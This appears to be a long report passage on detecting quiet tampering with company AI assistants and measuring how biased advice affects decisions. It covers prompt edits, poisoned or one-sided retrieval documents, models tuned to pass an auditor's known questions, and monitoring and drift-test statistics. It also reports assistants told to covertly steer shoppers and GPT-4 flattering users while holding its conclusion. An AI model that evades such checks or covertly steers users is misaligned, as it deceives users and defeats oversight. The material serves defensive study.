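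Their experiment also left the original data intact, so an agent that looked again could find the right answer. In a smaller controlled test, agents that started over succeeded in all 48 attempts when the data was clean and failed in all 48 when all the relevant entries were still altered. Someone who edits the pump maker's template changes the original, so an assistant that rereads the template will find the same altered weights.

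## Why a quiet change is hard to detect

A company that suspects tampering needs to find out both whether someone has changed the stored configuration and whether the assistant's advice has changed. Either can happen without the other. An intruder may edit a line of the pump manufacturer's prompt that doesn't affect the answer to any question the strategy team asks. An update by the model's supplier may change the advice the team gets even though every file is still as the company approved it.

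### Comparing the stored files

If the company kept a copy of the approved configuration, software can check the stored files against it in seconds. The software computes a hash (digital fingerprint) of each text, which changes if anyone alters even a comma, and compares it with the hash of the approved version. This detects a weight cut from 0.40 to 0.33 as easily as a rewritten prompt, without anyone having to know which country the pump maker should enter.

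A mismatch proves only that the text differs, so someone still has to find out who changed it and who approved the change. The knowledge base and the memory change all the time, so mismatches there are normal, and a planted market study would show up as just one of many new files.

The check also has to cover the copy the model receives. CodeWall notes that companies store prompts in databases, pass them between programs and keep temporary copies in settings files. If the software checks a master copy while the live service reads an altered row in a database, the check will find no change. The approved hashes need protection too, because an intruder who can replace both the prompt and its recorded hash can make the altered prompt pass.

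### Does a changed prompt leave a trail?

A company without an approved copy of the configuration has to rely on logs. In its article on Lilli, CodeWall claimed that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail", unlike an attack on a server, because no files change and no unusual processes run. Kiledjian replies that this depends on whether the company logs database commands, keeps earlier versions of its configuration and looks for anomalies. He says mature organisations may log or detect such an edit.

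As CodeWall says, monitoring that watches only servers and program files would miss an overwritten prompt, because changing one row in a database disturbs neither. But many databases can also record the commands they run. If that record is switched on, it shows when the edit was made and from which account, and if the company also keeps versions of its prompts, the old one still exists. With neither, the old text may be gone. CodeWall's own article says that prompts "rarely have access controls, version history, or integrity monitoring", which suggests that the trail is missing because companies don't keep one.

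Even in a complete log, a malicious edit can look routine. CodeWall's agent sent its commands through Lilli's search function, so the database would probably have recorded them under the platform's own account, which writes to it all day. To find an edit, an investigator would have to notice a search request that touched the prompts. The break-in itself left more evidence than an edit would have. The agent made fifteen attempts and learned from the error message each one produced, and a server that logs errors would have kept those messages.

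How long a company keeps its logs also matters. The flaw in Lilli may have been open for more than two years, and 90 days of logs could rule out tampering only during those 90 days. McKinsey has not published what Lilli recorded, so outsiders can't settle the dispute in that case.

### What a model's name does not fix

The pump maker cannot hash the model because it runs on the supplier's machines. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, tested the nearest substitute, a code that OpenAI attached to its replies to identify the setup that produced them. For two months they sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names, in batches of 100 requests with identical settings.

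The 69,600 replies contained between 37 and 223 different codes for each name. The most common code for any name appeared in at most 18.8 per cent of its replies. The same was true of dated versions, which researchers and auditors widely treat as fixed.

A new code does not show that the answers have changed. OpenAI does not publish exactly what the code covers, and a move to different hardware may alter it, so a customer who treated every new code as a warning would get warnings constantly. OpenAI now marks the code as deprecated and leaves it out of its newer interface.

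Ristea and Mavroudis suggest that suppliers could run models on protected hardware that signs each answer together with proof of the configuration that produced it. Customers could then check the supplier's side as easily as they check a file, but this requires the supplier's cooperation and equipment that most AI services lack. Until suppliers provide such proof, customers can judge the model only by its answers.

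### Leanings that nobody planted

Suppose the pump maker's assistant recommends country A in 65 of 100 runs. The strategy team can't score those answers as right or wrong. The lopsided result doesn't prove tampering either, because untampered models also have biases.

Fortune (2026) describes a study led by the Esade Business School in Barcelona, in which researchers asked several language models for guidance on a workplace issue. The models favoured answers that matched current buzzwords over answers that fitted the situation, a tendency the researchers named "trendslop". An assistant with this tendency might recommend a fashionable digital partnership in country A over a plain sales office in country B, even if nobody had tampered with its configuration.

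*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) concerns a more specific bias, the tendency to place AI options above other plausible ones. Its experiments cover ranked recommendations, salary estimates and estimates of how many degrees AI programmes award. One test changes only the job title and keeps the job description the same, so any difference in the estimated salary must come from the title or from chance. The pump maker could run a similar test by swapping the names of two suppliers in a question and changing nothing else.

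Company names can have a large effect when the options are otherwise equal. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) asked three commercial models to recommend skincare products. When all the products had the same specifications, the models recommended well-known brands every time. A competitor could remove this advantage with a rating lead of less than a tenth of a star. Recommending skincare is very different from advising on market entry, but the pattern suggests that a model's existing bias decides near-ties, the same decisions that a small act of tampering can change.

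The result also means that poorly chosen test questions can miss tampering. If the assistant already picks a famous valve supplier whenever the valves are equal, an altered prompt that favours this supplier cannot raise the rate. The tampering would show up only in questions where a rival's valve is slightly better.

A test for tampering needs to compare the assistant's behaviour with its own earlier behaviour. Comparing it with an even split between the options, or with another model's answers, would not separate the effect of tampering from the model's ordinary preferences.

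### How many answers a test needs

A behavioural test is a fixed set of questions that the company puts to the assistant repeatedly to see whether its answers have shifted. Because answers vary from run to run, the company has to compare rates. Let *p*₁ be the share of answers that recommended country A under the approved version and *p*₂ the share under the version in doubt, with *n* independent answers from each. The standard error of the difference, which measures how far chance alone typically moves it, is

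$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

A common standard is to accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and to demand an 80 per cent chance (the test's power) of noticing a real change. The alarm threshold then lies 1.96 standard errors from zero. A real shift has to exceed the threshold by another 0.84 standard errors to cross it in four tests out of five. The smallest shift the test can reliably detect is the sum, 2.8 standard errors, which is the rule that Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, also uses. Solving for *n* gives

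$$n = \frac{2.8^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

For a rise from 50 to 70 per cent, the calculation is 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.21) / 0.04, or about 90.

| Recommendations for country A | Independent answers needed from each version |
|---|---|
| Rise from 50% to 70% | About 90 |
| Rise from 50% to 60% | About 385 |
| Rise from 50% to 55% | About 1,560 |

Halving the shift roughly quadruples the number of answers needed. If an attacker settles for a five-point rise, the company must collect more than 3,000 answers in all and classify each one by the country it recommends. For a 90 per cent chance of catching the ten-point rise, the company would need just over 500 answers per version instead of 385.

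A test that finds no change can also miss a real one. If the pump maker collects 90 answers from each version and both come out at exactly 50 per cent, the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference still runs from about −12 to +12 points. A tilt large enough to matter in a close decision could fall within that range.

Asking one question in six different wordings does not produce six independent pieces of evidence about the assistant, because the answers tend to be correlated. In Kaplan's data, this correlation multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. In the worst case, the pump maker would need about 1,155 answers to detect the ten-point rise. Asking the identical question 385 times avoids this problem but gives an accurate result only for that question.

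Frequent testing produces false alarms. At the 5 per cent significance level, a weekly test of an unchanged assistant would raise two or three false alarms a year. If the company divided its questions into twenty subjects and tested each separately, at least one subject would raise a false alarm in 64 per cent of rounds. A stricter threshold would cut the false alarms, but the test would need even more answers to detect a real change.

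### Comparing a model with itself

The formula assumes that chance is the only source of noise. Kaplan tested this assumption by having 40 versions and setups of two small open-weight models answer the same questions twice, so that the true difference between the two sets of answers was zero. One group of 180 questions, with 30 basic questions in six wordings each, was about whether a model would seek more resources or influence than its task required.

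The two readings of the same model typically differed by about 3 percentage points. In 2 of the 40 comparisons, the difference would have counted as statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, which is the number expected by chance. Without measuring the same model twice, a company might mistake a three-point change for the first sign of tampering.

Kaplan also separated the models' randomness from the errors of the classifier, the second model that labelled the replies. The classifier accounted for only 2 to 16 per cent of the variability, so asking more questions improves precision far more than a better classifier would. A somewhat biased classifier can still be useful if it is consistent, because the same bias affects both sets of answers and largely cancels out when they are compared. In the flight experiments, three judges gave very different rates for the same replies, so a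 company that changed judges between two tests could wrongly conclude that the assistant's leaning had changed.

Precision also depends on how often the model already gives a particular answer. When one model gave the desired answer about 95 per cent of the time, Kaplan's 30 basic questions could detect a drop of roughly 3 points. For models that gave it 63 to 85 per cent of the time, the smallest detectable shift was 6.5 to 11 points. This makes a small bias hard to detect on strategy questions, because the questions most susceptible to it are those on which the assistant is nearly undecided and its answers vary most.

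### Questions the test never asks

Collecting more answers does not help if the test questions miss the altered subject. For example, if someone edits the pump maker's configuration to favour one valve supplier and none of the questions mentions that supplier, the test could miss the change even with a million answers.

A test that names the supplier in only one question may miss the tampering if the company looks only at the overall score. For example, a test might have 40 questions, each a choice between two options that the assistant normally picks equally often. If the tampering makes it choose the favoured supplier every time in the one question that names it, the overall rate rises only from 50 to 51.25 per cent. By the formula above, the company would need about 25,000 answers per version to detect that rise. If it looked at that question separately, it could detect the change after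 ten or so answers.

In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) recommend scoring each kind of risk separately for this reason. They gave seven Claude models 25 programming tasks in three groups. Code for logins and databases stayed stable across the models, while tasks that required a strict output format went wrong in several ways. Kaplan similarly found in a preliminary run that an overall score across seven traits did not change although two of the traits had clearly shifted. But separate scores cover only the subjects somebody thought to include, and the pump maker may deal with hundreds of suppliers.

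An attacker who knows the test can also avoid it. Pham and Le's work on prompts that cause misbehaviour only under certain conditions shows why a clean result on familiar questions is weak reassurance. Ristea and Mavroudis consider a supplier that tunes a changed model to give the old answers to an auditor's known questions. They propose using a public set of questions, so that others can repeat the test, and a private set that is regularly replaced. If answers to the private set change while answers to the public set don't, someone has probably adapted the model to the test.

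The same precaution would make sense for a company worried about intruders. An intruder who can read the chat messages, as CodeWall says it could in Lilli, would also see any test questions the pump maker had typed into the ordinary chat window.

### Watching a service for drift

Infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 remained undetected for weeks and at their peak affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites three incidents that year in which rogue employees or bad updates changed Grok's system prompt.

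Ordinary monitoring misses such changes because it records whether a service responds and how fast. *AI Assurance* (2026) gives the example of a travel assistant that has long followed an instruction to list non-stop flights first. After an unannounced model update, it occasionally ignores the instruction. This produces no errors, but users grow less satisfied, and the problem lasts for weeks before anyone notices the pattern. The paper recommends running a fixed set of prompts continuously, not just before a release.

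Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, built a system that does this without access to the model's weights. Every few hours it sends a service 800 short requests from a fixed set and converts the replies into vectors. It then computes how far the new replies lie from the old ones. If *X* and *X′* are two old replies to a prompt and *Y* and *Y′* are two new ones, the distance is

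$$E = 2\,\overline{\lVert X - Y\rVert} - \overline{\lVert X - X'\rVert} - \overline{\lVert Y - Y'\rVert}$$

where a bar means the average over all such pairs. The last two terms subtract the variation within each set, so *E* is close to zero when the old and new replies differ from each other no more than they differ among themselves. To judge whether a value is unusually large, the software shuffles old and new replies together many times, splits them at random and counts how often chance produces a distance at least as great. It also adds up the evidence from successive rounds, which lets it test often without a flood of false alarms.

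The researchers then deliberately changed a model in five ways. The system detected four of the changes in the next round, including a different model version and a cheaper, less precise form of the same weights. It took 18 rounds to detect the fifth, a reduction from 0.7 to 0.6 in temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of words. A small adjustment to one setting can therefore go unnoticed for some time, even though replacing a model is apparently easy to detect. None of the five changes altered a system prompt.

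The system also monitored the model Kimi-K2 at several hosting companies in November 2025. It recorded no change on the developer's own service, but at another host, DeepInfra, nearly every round triggered an alarm. A customer there could hardly use such alarms to find tampering, because the service appeared to change constantly even in normal operation.

Chauvin and colleagues found a cheaper method. At the lowest temperature, a model nearly always begins its reply to a given input with the same token. But for some inputs the two most likely tokens are almost tied, and a tiny change in the model can settle the tie. The software finds these inputs by submitting random texts three times each and keeping those that produce different first tokens. On most services the search takes fewer than 1,500 requests. Checking the same inputs later costs about a thirtieth as much as using comparable methods.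 Chauvin and colleagues tried the approach on 131 services.

A test this sensitive might raise an alarm over a harmless edit, such as an administrator replacing "concise" with "brief" in the system prompt. The pump maker couldn't tell from the alarm alone whether recommendations had moved towards country A. A test built from market-entry questions would measure the advice itself, but it would need hundreds of answers, as calculated above.

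### Telling tampering from an ordinary update

Once a test has found a real shift, the company still has to explain it. Chishti and colleagues saw Claude Sonnet 4 write a database function that passed every test one day and failed one test the next day. They suspected an unannounced change at the supplier. But they ran each prompt only three to five times and found that the same prompt could pass in one run and fail in another, so chance could also explain the failure. They acknowledge that a customer often can't tell new weights from a new safety policy, a change in the servers or ordinary randomness.

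When the model and the prompt change together, *AI Assurance* advises testing each change separately before testing the combination. The pump maker could apply this by running its approved prompt and its live prompt on the same day, with the same model and the same frozen copy of the documents. An update by the supplier would then affect both sets of answers, and any difference beyond chance would come from the prompts.

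A company that still has the approved prompt can detect an edit by comparing that text with the current prompt. Comparing how the assistant behaves under each prompt also gives an estimate of how much the edit matters, which helps when the edit looks innocent. Behavioural comparison is the main evidence only where the company has no text to compare, especially for the supplier's model.

An assistant has to be tested with the same settings it uses in daily work. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, three-quarters of it harmful, and compared it with a version trained on correct advice. When the models reasoned before answering, they gave self-interested answers at almost the same rate. With reasoning switched off, the harmfully trained version gave the desired answer 30 percentage points less often. A few hundred tokens of reasoning had hidden most of the change. The experiment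 changed the weights of one small model, not a configuration, but a company that tests its assistant with reasoning on and then turns it off to save money could miss a bias in the same way.

In another experiment, Kaplan placed 100 harmful medical exchanges before each question, written as if the model had given the advice itself. The attitudes expressed in the unmodified model's answers changed by less than one point. However, the model more often ran out of space while reasoning, leaving 55 of 790 test questions unanswered, compared with none after correct examples. A company that discards unanswered questions before computing its score would miss the only sign that something was wrong with the prompt.

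### Screening the documents

A system can screen retrieved passages before the model answers. RobustRAG (Xiang and colleagues, 2024) has the model answer from passages separately and then combines the results, which limits the influence of a few false passages. TrustRAG (Zhou and colleagues, 2025) checks for groups of suspiciously similar passages and for conflicts with what the model learned in training. GRADA (Zheng and colleagues, 2025) lowers the rank of passages that closely match the question but have little in common with the other retrieved passages.

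Each method relies on a sign that accurate but one-sided documents need not show. If the seven true notes in favour of country A supply most of the retrieved passages, combining separate answers still favours country A. The notes need not look like copies of one another, because each makes a different argument, and they contradict nothing the model learned in training. They also resemble genuine market studies, since they discuss the same country with the same facts. Yang and colleagues shifted an assistant's answers with documents of this kind.

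Even for false documents, agreement is an ambiguous sign. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, built a detector called TRACE that searches for words which push the model towards an answer and recur in several passages. For each token, with vector *x*ᵢ, it measures

$$\text{Influence}(x_i) = \left\lVert \nabla_{x_i} \log P(y \mid x_{1:n}) \right\rVert$$

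Here *y* is a stock opening such as "Yes, the answer is:", and *P* is the probability that the model writes it after reading the passage *x*₁ to *x*ₙ. The expression measures how much a slight change in one token would alter that probability. TRACE collects the most influential words from each passage and keeps those that recur across passages. It then repeats the measurement with each of these words in place of the stock opening, and raises an alarm if influential words still recur.

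Chen and colleagues tested TRACE on the attack by Zou and colleagues, with five planted texts per question. At a balanced setting, it caught about 88 per cent of attacks and raised false alarms on about 13 per cent of clean questions, averaged over three small models. At a more sensitive setting, it also identified the attacker's chosen answer for roughly 90 per cent of questions on two of the three datasets.

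TRACE's false-alarm rate rose to 39 per cent when Chen and colleagues tested it on 17 clean sets of passages, each with at least three passages supporting the correct answer. They say that TRACE cannot distinguish a benign consensus from a malicious one. This is awkward for a company, which would normally trust a conclusion more when several independent reports reach it.

False alarms would also far outnumber real ones if attacks are rare. If one question in a thousand draws on planted documents, only about one alarm in 150 would be genuine at the balanced rates. Staff who had investigated a hundred false alarms would probably stop checking.

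TRACE suits questions with short factual answers. To reduce noise, it ignores words that already appear in the question. When the strategy team asks "should we enter country A or country B?", both possible answers are in the question, so TRACE would ignore the words the attacker is promoting. It would also miss an attack that uses a single planted document if its settings require a word to recur in three or four passages. Its calculation also needs access to the model's inner workings, which a company that rents a model from a supplier does not normally have.

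### Tracing an answer back to its sources

Other tools work backwards from a doubtful answer. RAGForensics, which Chen and colleagues used for comparison, uses a language model to identify which of the retrieved texts could have produced a particular wrong answer. Someone first has to suspect the answer, and a recommendation that competent analysts could defend gives them little reason to.

By checking a citation, an analyst can confirm that the assistant reported the source correctly, but not that the source itself is accurate. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) warns that an answer drawn from a stale document or a poisoned collection can look better grounded because it contains citations. If someone altered a tariff in the report on country B, the figure would pass the analyst's check. To find the error, the analyst would need an earlier copy of the report or a source outside the company.

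If the assistant retrieves documents that are accurate but one-sided, even an outside source will confirm each statement. The analyst could trace every sentence about country A's ports and taxes to a sound reference and never learn that the company also holds a report on the country's courts, because the assistant did not retrieve it. Citations cover only the documents the model read, so the analyst would have to look further down the search results or search for the opposing case to find the omitted ones.

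A planted set of notes like this may be easier to recognise from the upload records than from the text. If one account uploaded seven favourable notes on country A in the same week, that would be worth asking about, even if every sentence in them were true. A market-research team that had just finished a project on country A would leave the same pattern, so someone would still have to ask who commissioned the notes.

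## How biased advice affects people and decisions

A biased recommendation does no harm until somebody acts on it. Shopping experiments are one way to measure how readily people do, because researchers can tell an assistant to promote certain products and then count how often customers choose them.

### Choosing a book with a persuasive assistant

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,012 regular readers of e-books in the United States. Each participant chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 and expected to receive it. Software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so a person choosing blindly would pick a sponsored one about 20 per cent of the time. The researchers registered their predictions in advance, which makes it harder to present a chance result as one they had predicted.

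Some participants used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. The others talked to an assistant that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. One version of the assistant also put sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. Three other versions had instructions to steer people towards the sponsored books.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
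|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral assistant | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant told to persuade and to conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

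Replacing the search page with a neutral assistant made a difference of only 4.4 points, which could be due to chance. Instructing the assistant to persuade added another 34 points. The flight experiments had shown that models often follow an instruction to favour a sponsor, and in this experiment people followed the models' advice. The five models did not differ significantly.

Labelling the promoted products did little to stop people choosing them. Salvi and colleagues told one group beforehand that the assistant would promote some products, and marked those products throughout, yet more than half of the group still chose one. The drop of 5.7 points from the unlabelled version was not statistically significant. They suggest that people noticed the label but didn't connect it to the way the assistant was describing the books.

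Concealment made the assistant less persuasive, but participants still chose sponsored options about 14 percentage points more often than with the neutral version. Only 14.6 per cent of participants in the covert group reported noticing any bias. The labelled and covert versions ran in February 2026, after the other three had finished, so comparisons between these two and the earlier three are not strictly randomised, though the differences are large enough that this probably matters little.

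The assistant seldom needed to lie to promote sponsored books. Outright false claims were only 3 percentage points more common in its descriptions of sponsored books than of other books. Much more often, it added caveats to the unsponsored books or described them briefly and flatly. These two tactics predicted whether people chose a sponsored book better than any form of praise for that book did. The models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so these tactics may not have caused the choices.

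Afterwards, participants could keep their book or take a dollar. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by about 5 points in the groups that had faced persuasion, a drop equal to roughly one in seven of those who had kept theirs. People mostly stood by choices that someone else had influenced, so a company can't treat satisfied users as evidence that its assistant is unbiased.

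### From a book to a corporate strategy

A strategy team that asks for a shortlist of acquisition targets is in a similar position to the readers, because the assistant supplies both the options and their descriptions. At the pump manufacturer, an altered assistant could add a caveat to each of country B's strengths and none to country A's. Every caveat might be true, and an analyst would probably see them as ordinary caution.

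The experiment differs from corporate strategy in most other ways. The books cost $7.40 on average, the study took about 11 minutes, and the researchers asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere. A company spends months deciding whether to build a factory abroad and can ask a distributor for information. Its managers also tend to start with a favourite option, whereas few readers have a settled preference among thousands of unfamiliar books.

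Salvi and colleagues studied only a single session and leave open whether the effect extends to expensive purchases. They point out that repeated use could make people either more trusting or more suspicious. The percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to decisions about market entry.

The experiment also resembles some kinds of tampering more than others. Its assistant was instructed to persuade, as an assistant with an altered system prompt might be. An assistant that has only retrieved one-sided documents has no such instruction and may describe country B fairly wherever its sources do.

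### When professionals receive wrong advice

An early test in 2023 suggested that professionals may not resist bad advice, even though they know more about their subject than most shoppers do and are accountable for the result. BCG reported that its consultants did 23 per cent worse with GPT-4 than without it on a business problem beyond the model's abilities. More recent experiments have used newer models, and in some of them the researchers planted the errors.

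NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). About 70 per cent did so. Physicians whose version contained deliberate, clinically significant errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose version was error-free, so the course evidently did not fully protect them.

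Experience only partly protects people from bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust. A tampered assistant would build trust in the same way, since it would still be right about nearly everything outside the subject of the tampering.

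*AI Knows Best?* (2025) found a smaller advantage for expertise in decisions about tutoring. When the AI labelled an answer wrongly and gave no reasons, tutors got the question wrong 66 per cent of the time and paid online participants 75.5 per cent. When the AI explained its label in text, as an advisory assistant nearly always does with its advice, the two groups no longer differed significantly.

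These tasks had right answers. A hiring experiment measured preferences instead, which makes it closer to the case of a quiet bias. According to *BiasLab* (2026), people who received recommendations from a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90 per cent of the time. Without AI, people chose from each group equally often.

Managers can also make mistakes with an assistant that nobody has altered. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, showed nearly 300 managers and executives recent share prices for the chip maker Nvidia and asked them to predict the price a month later. Half could then consult ChatGPT, while the other half talked to their peers. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and more confident, and their forecasts got worse. Talking to peers made people more cautious and improved their forecasts.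 However, everyone was predicting the price of the same share, and the optimists might have done better in a month when Nvidia rose sharply.

General warnings that an AI assistant can make mistakes seem to achieve little. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed experiments on how people respond to AI errors and found that such warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, medical students who saw the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" were no less inclined to take its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail worked better and helped people catch errors in three kinds of task, but a company can't write such a description for tampering it hasn't discovered.

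Warnings about individual answers may also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked on six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, which combined ratings from three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

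The traffic light depends on whether the other models can recognise a bad answer. Three models could probably agree that a diagnosis was wrong. But if the pump maker gave all three the same altered template and one-sided documents, they might all recommend country A.

### From a first draft to a board decision

Suppose the pump maker hires a consultancy to choose between the two countries, and someone has altered the consultancy's assistant so that it favours country A in close cases. A junior consultant asks the assistant for a first draft. She is best placed to catch the bias, because she can open the reports behind the draft and search for others it left out. If she wrote down her own view beforehand, she can also see where the draft differs from it.

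Arguing with the assistant is less useful. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study of 72 BCG consultants who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts. When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 typically produced more figures to support it. If they persisted, it apologised and flattered them but kept its conclusion.

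GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may change their answers more easily when challenged. Downes also doubts that the task had a correct answer, and without one GPT-4 had no obvious reason to change its response. The same doubt applies to the pump maker's question, which is why the consultant would learn so little by arguing with the assistant. It would defend a sound recommendation and a tampered one in much the same way, and any altered configuration would also shape its replies to her objections.

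The draft then goes to the rest of the team. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers improved on a highly accurate algorithm by correcting a few of its errors. They succeeded mainly where the algorithm's reasons contradicted each other, and their decisions got worse when they disagreed with the algorithm too often. A market-entry report built on altered weights may contain no such contradictions, so the consultancy's reviewers might lack that signal.

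They would have to rely on what they know from elsewhere. A colleague who has worked in country B might object that its regulator is far more predictable than the draft implies. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, found something similar in small-business lending. Loan officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when decisions drew on soft information, which is hard to record in a database.

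A second reviewer adds less if both check the draft with the same assistant. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 30 per cent chance of spotting the bias. If they work independently, the chance that all three miss it is

$$0.7^3 \approx 0.34$$

If all three ask the altered assistant whether the draft is balanced, they will tend to miss the bias together, and the chance that they all miss it could stay close to 70 per cent.

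Next, the consultancy turns the draft into a client paper with a partner's name on it. The name may make the advice more persuasive. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) reports a field experiment at a large European savings bank, where customers were more likely to follow investment advice when a human banker had the final say than when it came from AI alone. The difference was greatest for riskier investments. The banker's involvement did not make the advice worse, so the customers' trust was not misplaced there. But the pump maker can't tell whether the partner examined the recommendation or only edited the wording.

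The client can still ask how far ahead country A came, who set the weights and how small a change in them would reverse the result. These questions are most useful while the consultancy is still working on the analysis. The client's own sales staff may also know things about country B that contradict the paper.

By the time the paper reaches the board, it may be a few pages long and end in a single recommendation. Directors can't check dozens of sources in an afternoon, but they can contribute information that never passed through the assistant, such as a lender's private doubts about country A. They could also ask someone outside the project to argue for country B. Talking to peers helped the managers in the Nvidia experiment, but it may help directors less because they have all read the same biased paper.

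After the decision, the consultancy files the paper in its knowledge base. A year later, another team asks about country A, and the assistant retrieves the paper as a polished report that a partner approved. By then, the consultancy may have found and reversed the tampering without knowing that it had biased this paper. Poor sales in country A might prompt someone to reread the paper, but those sales would not show that country B would have done better, because the company never went there.

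### The Deloitte report in Australia

AI errors that involved no tampering have already passed through several of these checks. In December 2024 the Australian government hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the computer system behind the Targeted Compliance Framework, a set of rules for penalising jobseekers who miss their obligations. Deloitte dated its final report 4 July 2025.

Emails released by the client, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, show that an official sent Deloitte a list of formatting problems beforehand, on 1 July. The list covered page numbers and links, including broken links in 11 footnotes, but not whether the cited works existed.

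The errors came to light on 22 August, seven weeks after the date of the report, when a journalist sent the department a welfare academic's list of them. Chris Rudge, a researcher at Sydney University, said he had alerted the media (Fortune, 2025). The report attributed two books to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that she had written neither. It also quoted paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs.

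According to letters released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, Deloitte explained that its staff had used generative AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. The department complained that Deloitte had not disclosed this at first, and asked it to refund the last instalment of the fee, A$97,587.11. Nothing in the letters suggests that anyone had tampered with the AI tools.

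Deloitte corrected the citations and the case summary, and said that the changes did not affect its findings or recommendations. But Rudge argued that nobody could trust recommendations with such a flawed foundation, according to PQ Magazine's *AI errors ‘star’ in Deloitte report*. The correspondence doesn't settle who is right. An invented footnote shows that nobody checked it, but the conclusion it was cited for may rest on other evidence.

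A subtle bias would leave few of the signs that exposed these errors. A library catalogue showed that the books were invented, and the court order showed that the quotation was wrong. If someone had planted accurate but one-sided notes in the pump maker's knowledge base, every citation would lead to a real document that contained the quoted words.

One of the academic's complaints is closer to the problem a reviewer of biased advice would face. Deloitte had cited a real article by Terry Carney, under the wrong title, to support a principle for designing the system. The academic objected that the article argues against excessive conditions on welfare. Checking that the article existed would not have revealed this mismatch, because noticing it required knowing what Carney had argued.

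The government had also published the report, so any specialist in welfare law could read it. Only people the company chooses will see a confidential board paper on entering country A.

### Forty extra decisions out of 400

Bias in a single decision may be impossible to prove, but a shared assistant can repeat it many times. Suppose a consultancy's assistant advises clients on 400 choices between one valve supplier and an equally good rival. Before any tampering, it recommends each supplier half the time. Someone then alters its configuration so that it recommends the favoured supplier 60 per cent of the time. If clients always follow the advice, the supplier gains

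$$400 \times (0.60 - 0.50) = 40$$

extra contracts. A tilt of 10 points is smaller than the gap of about 14 points that Salvi and colleagues found between the covertly persuasive assistant and the neutral one, although their participants were choosing books.

An investigator who examined any one of the 400 decisions would probably find nothing wrong. The suppliers are equally good, so the client can always give respectable reasons for its choice. The favoured supplier wins about 240 times, but it would have won about 200 of those without the tampering, so the chance that the tampering caused any particular win is only about one in six.

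Ordinary human bias is less harmful in total because much of it cancels out. If 400 analysts each had a bias of 10 points, half towards one supplier and half towards the other, the expected result would still be 200 wins for each supplier. An altered assistant pushes all 400 choices the same way, an effect statisticians call correlated error.

The same correlation makes the pattern visible to anyone who can see all the decisions. For 400 independent, evenly balanced choices, the standard deviation is

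$$\sqrt{400 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} = 10$$

A total of 240 is four standard deviations above the expected 200, far too many to attribute to chance. But each client sees only its own decision. The consultancy could detect the pattern if it recorded its recommendations in a comparable form, but it would still have to rule out innocent explanations, such as a price cut by the favoured supplier.

If the two suppliers are equally good, each client loses almost nothing, but the rival, which has no access to the assistant, loses 40 contracts. Clients lose more if the tampering makes a worse supplier look equally good.

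### Decisions with many inputs and reviewers

Companies rarely make a large decision on an assistant's word. Entering a country also depends on financing, legal advice, negotiations with local partners and the views of people who have worked there, and any of these can overrule the assistant. The sum above assumes that clients always follow the advice. A more general version is

$$\text{extra decisions} = n \times \delta \times f$$

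where *n* is the number of close choices, *δ* is the tilt in the assistant's recommendations and *f* is the share of choices that the recommendation actually decides. If the assistant decides only one close choice in ten, the 40 extra contracts shrink to four. If only 100 of the 400 choices are close, and the tilt has no effect on the rest, the number shrinks to one.

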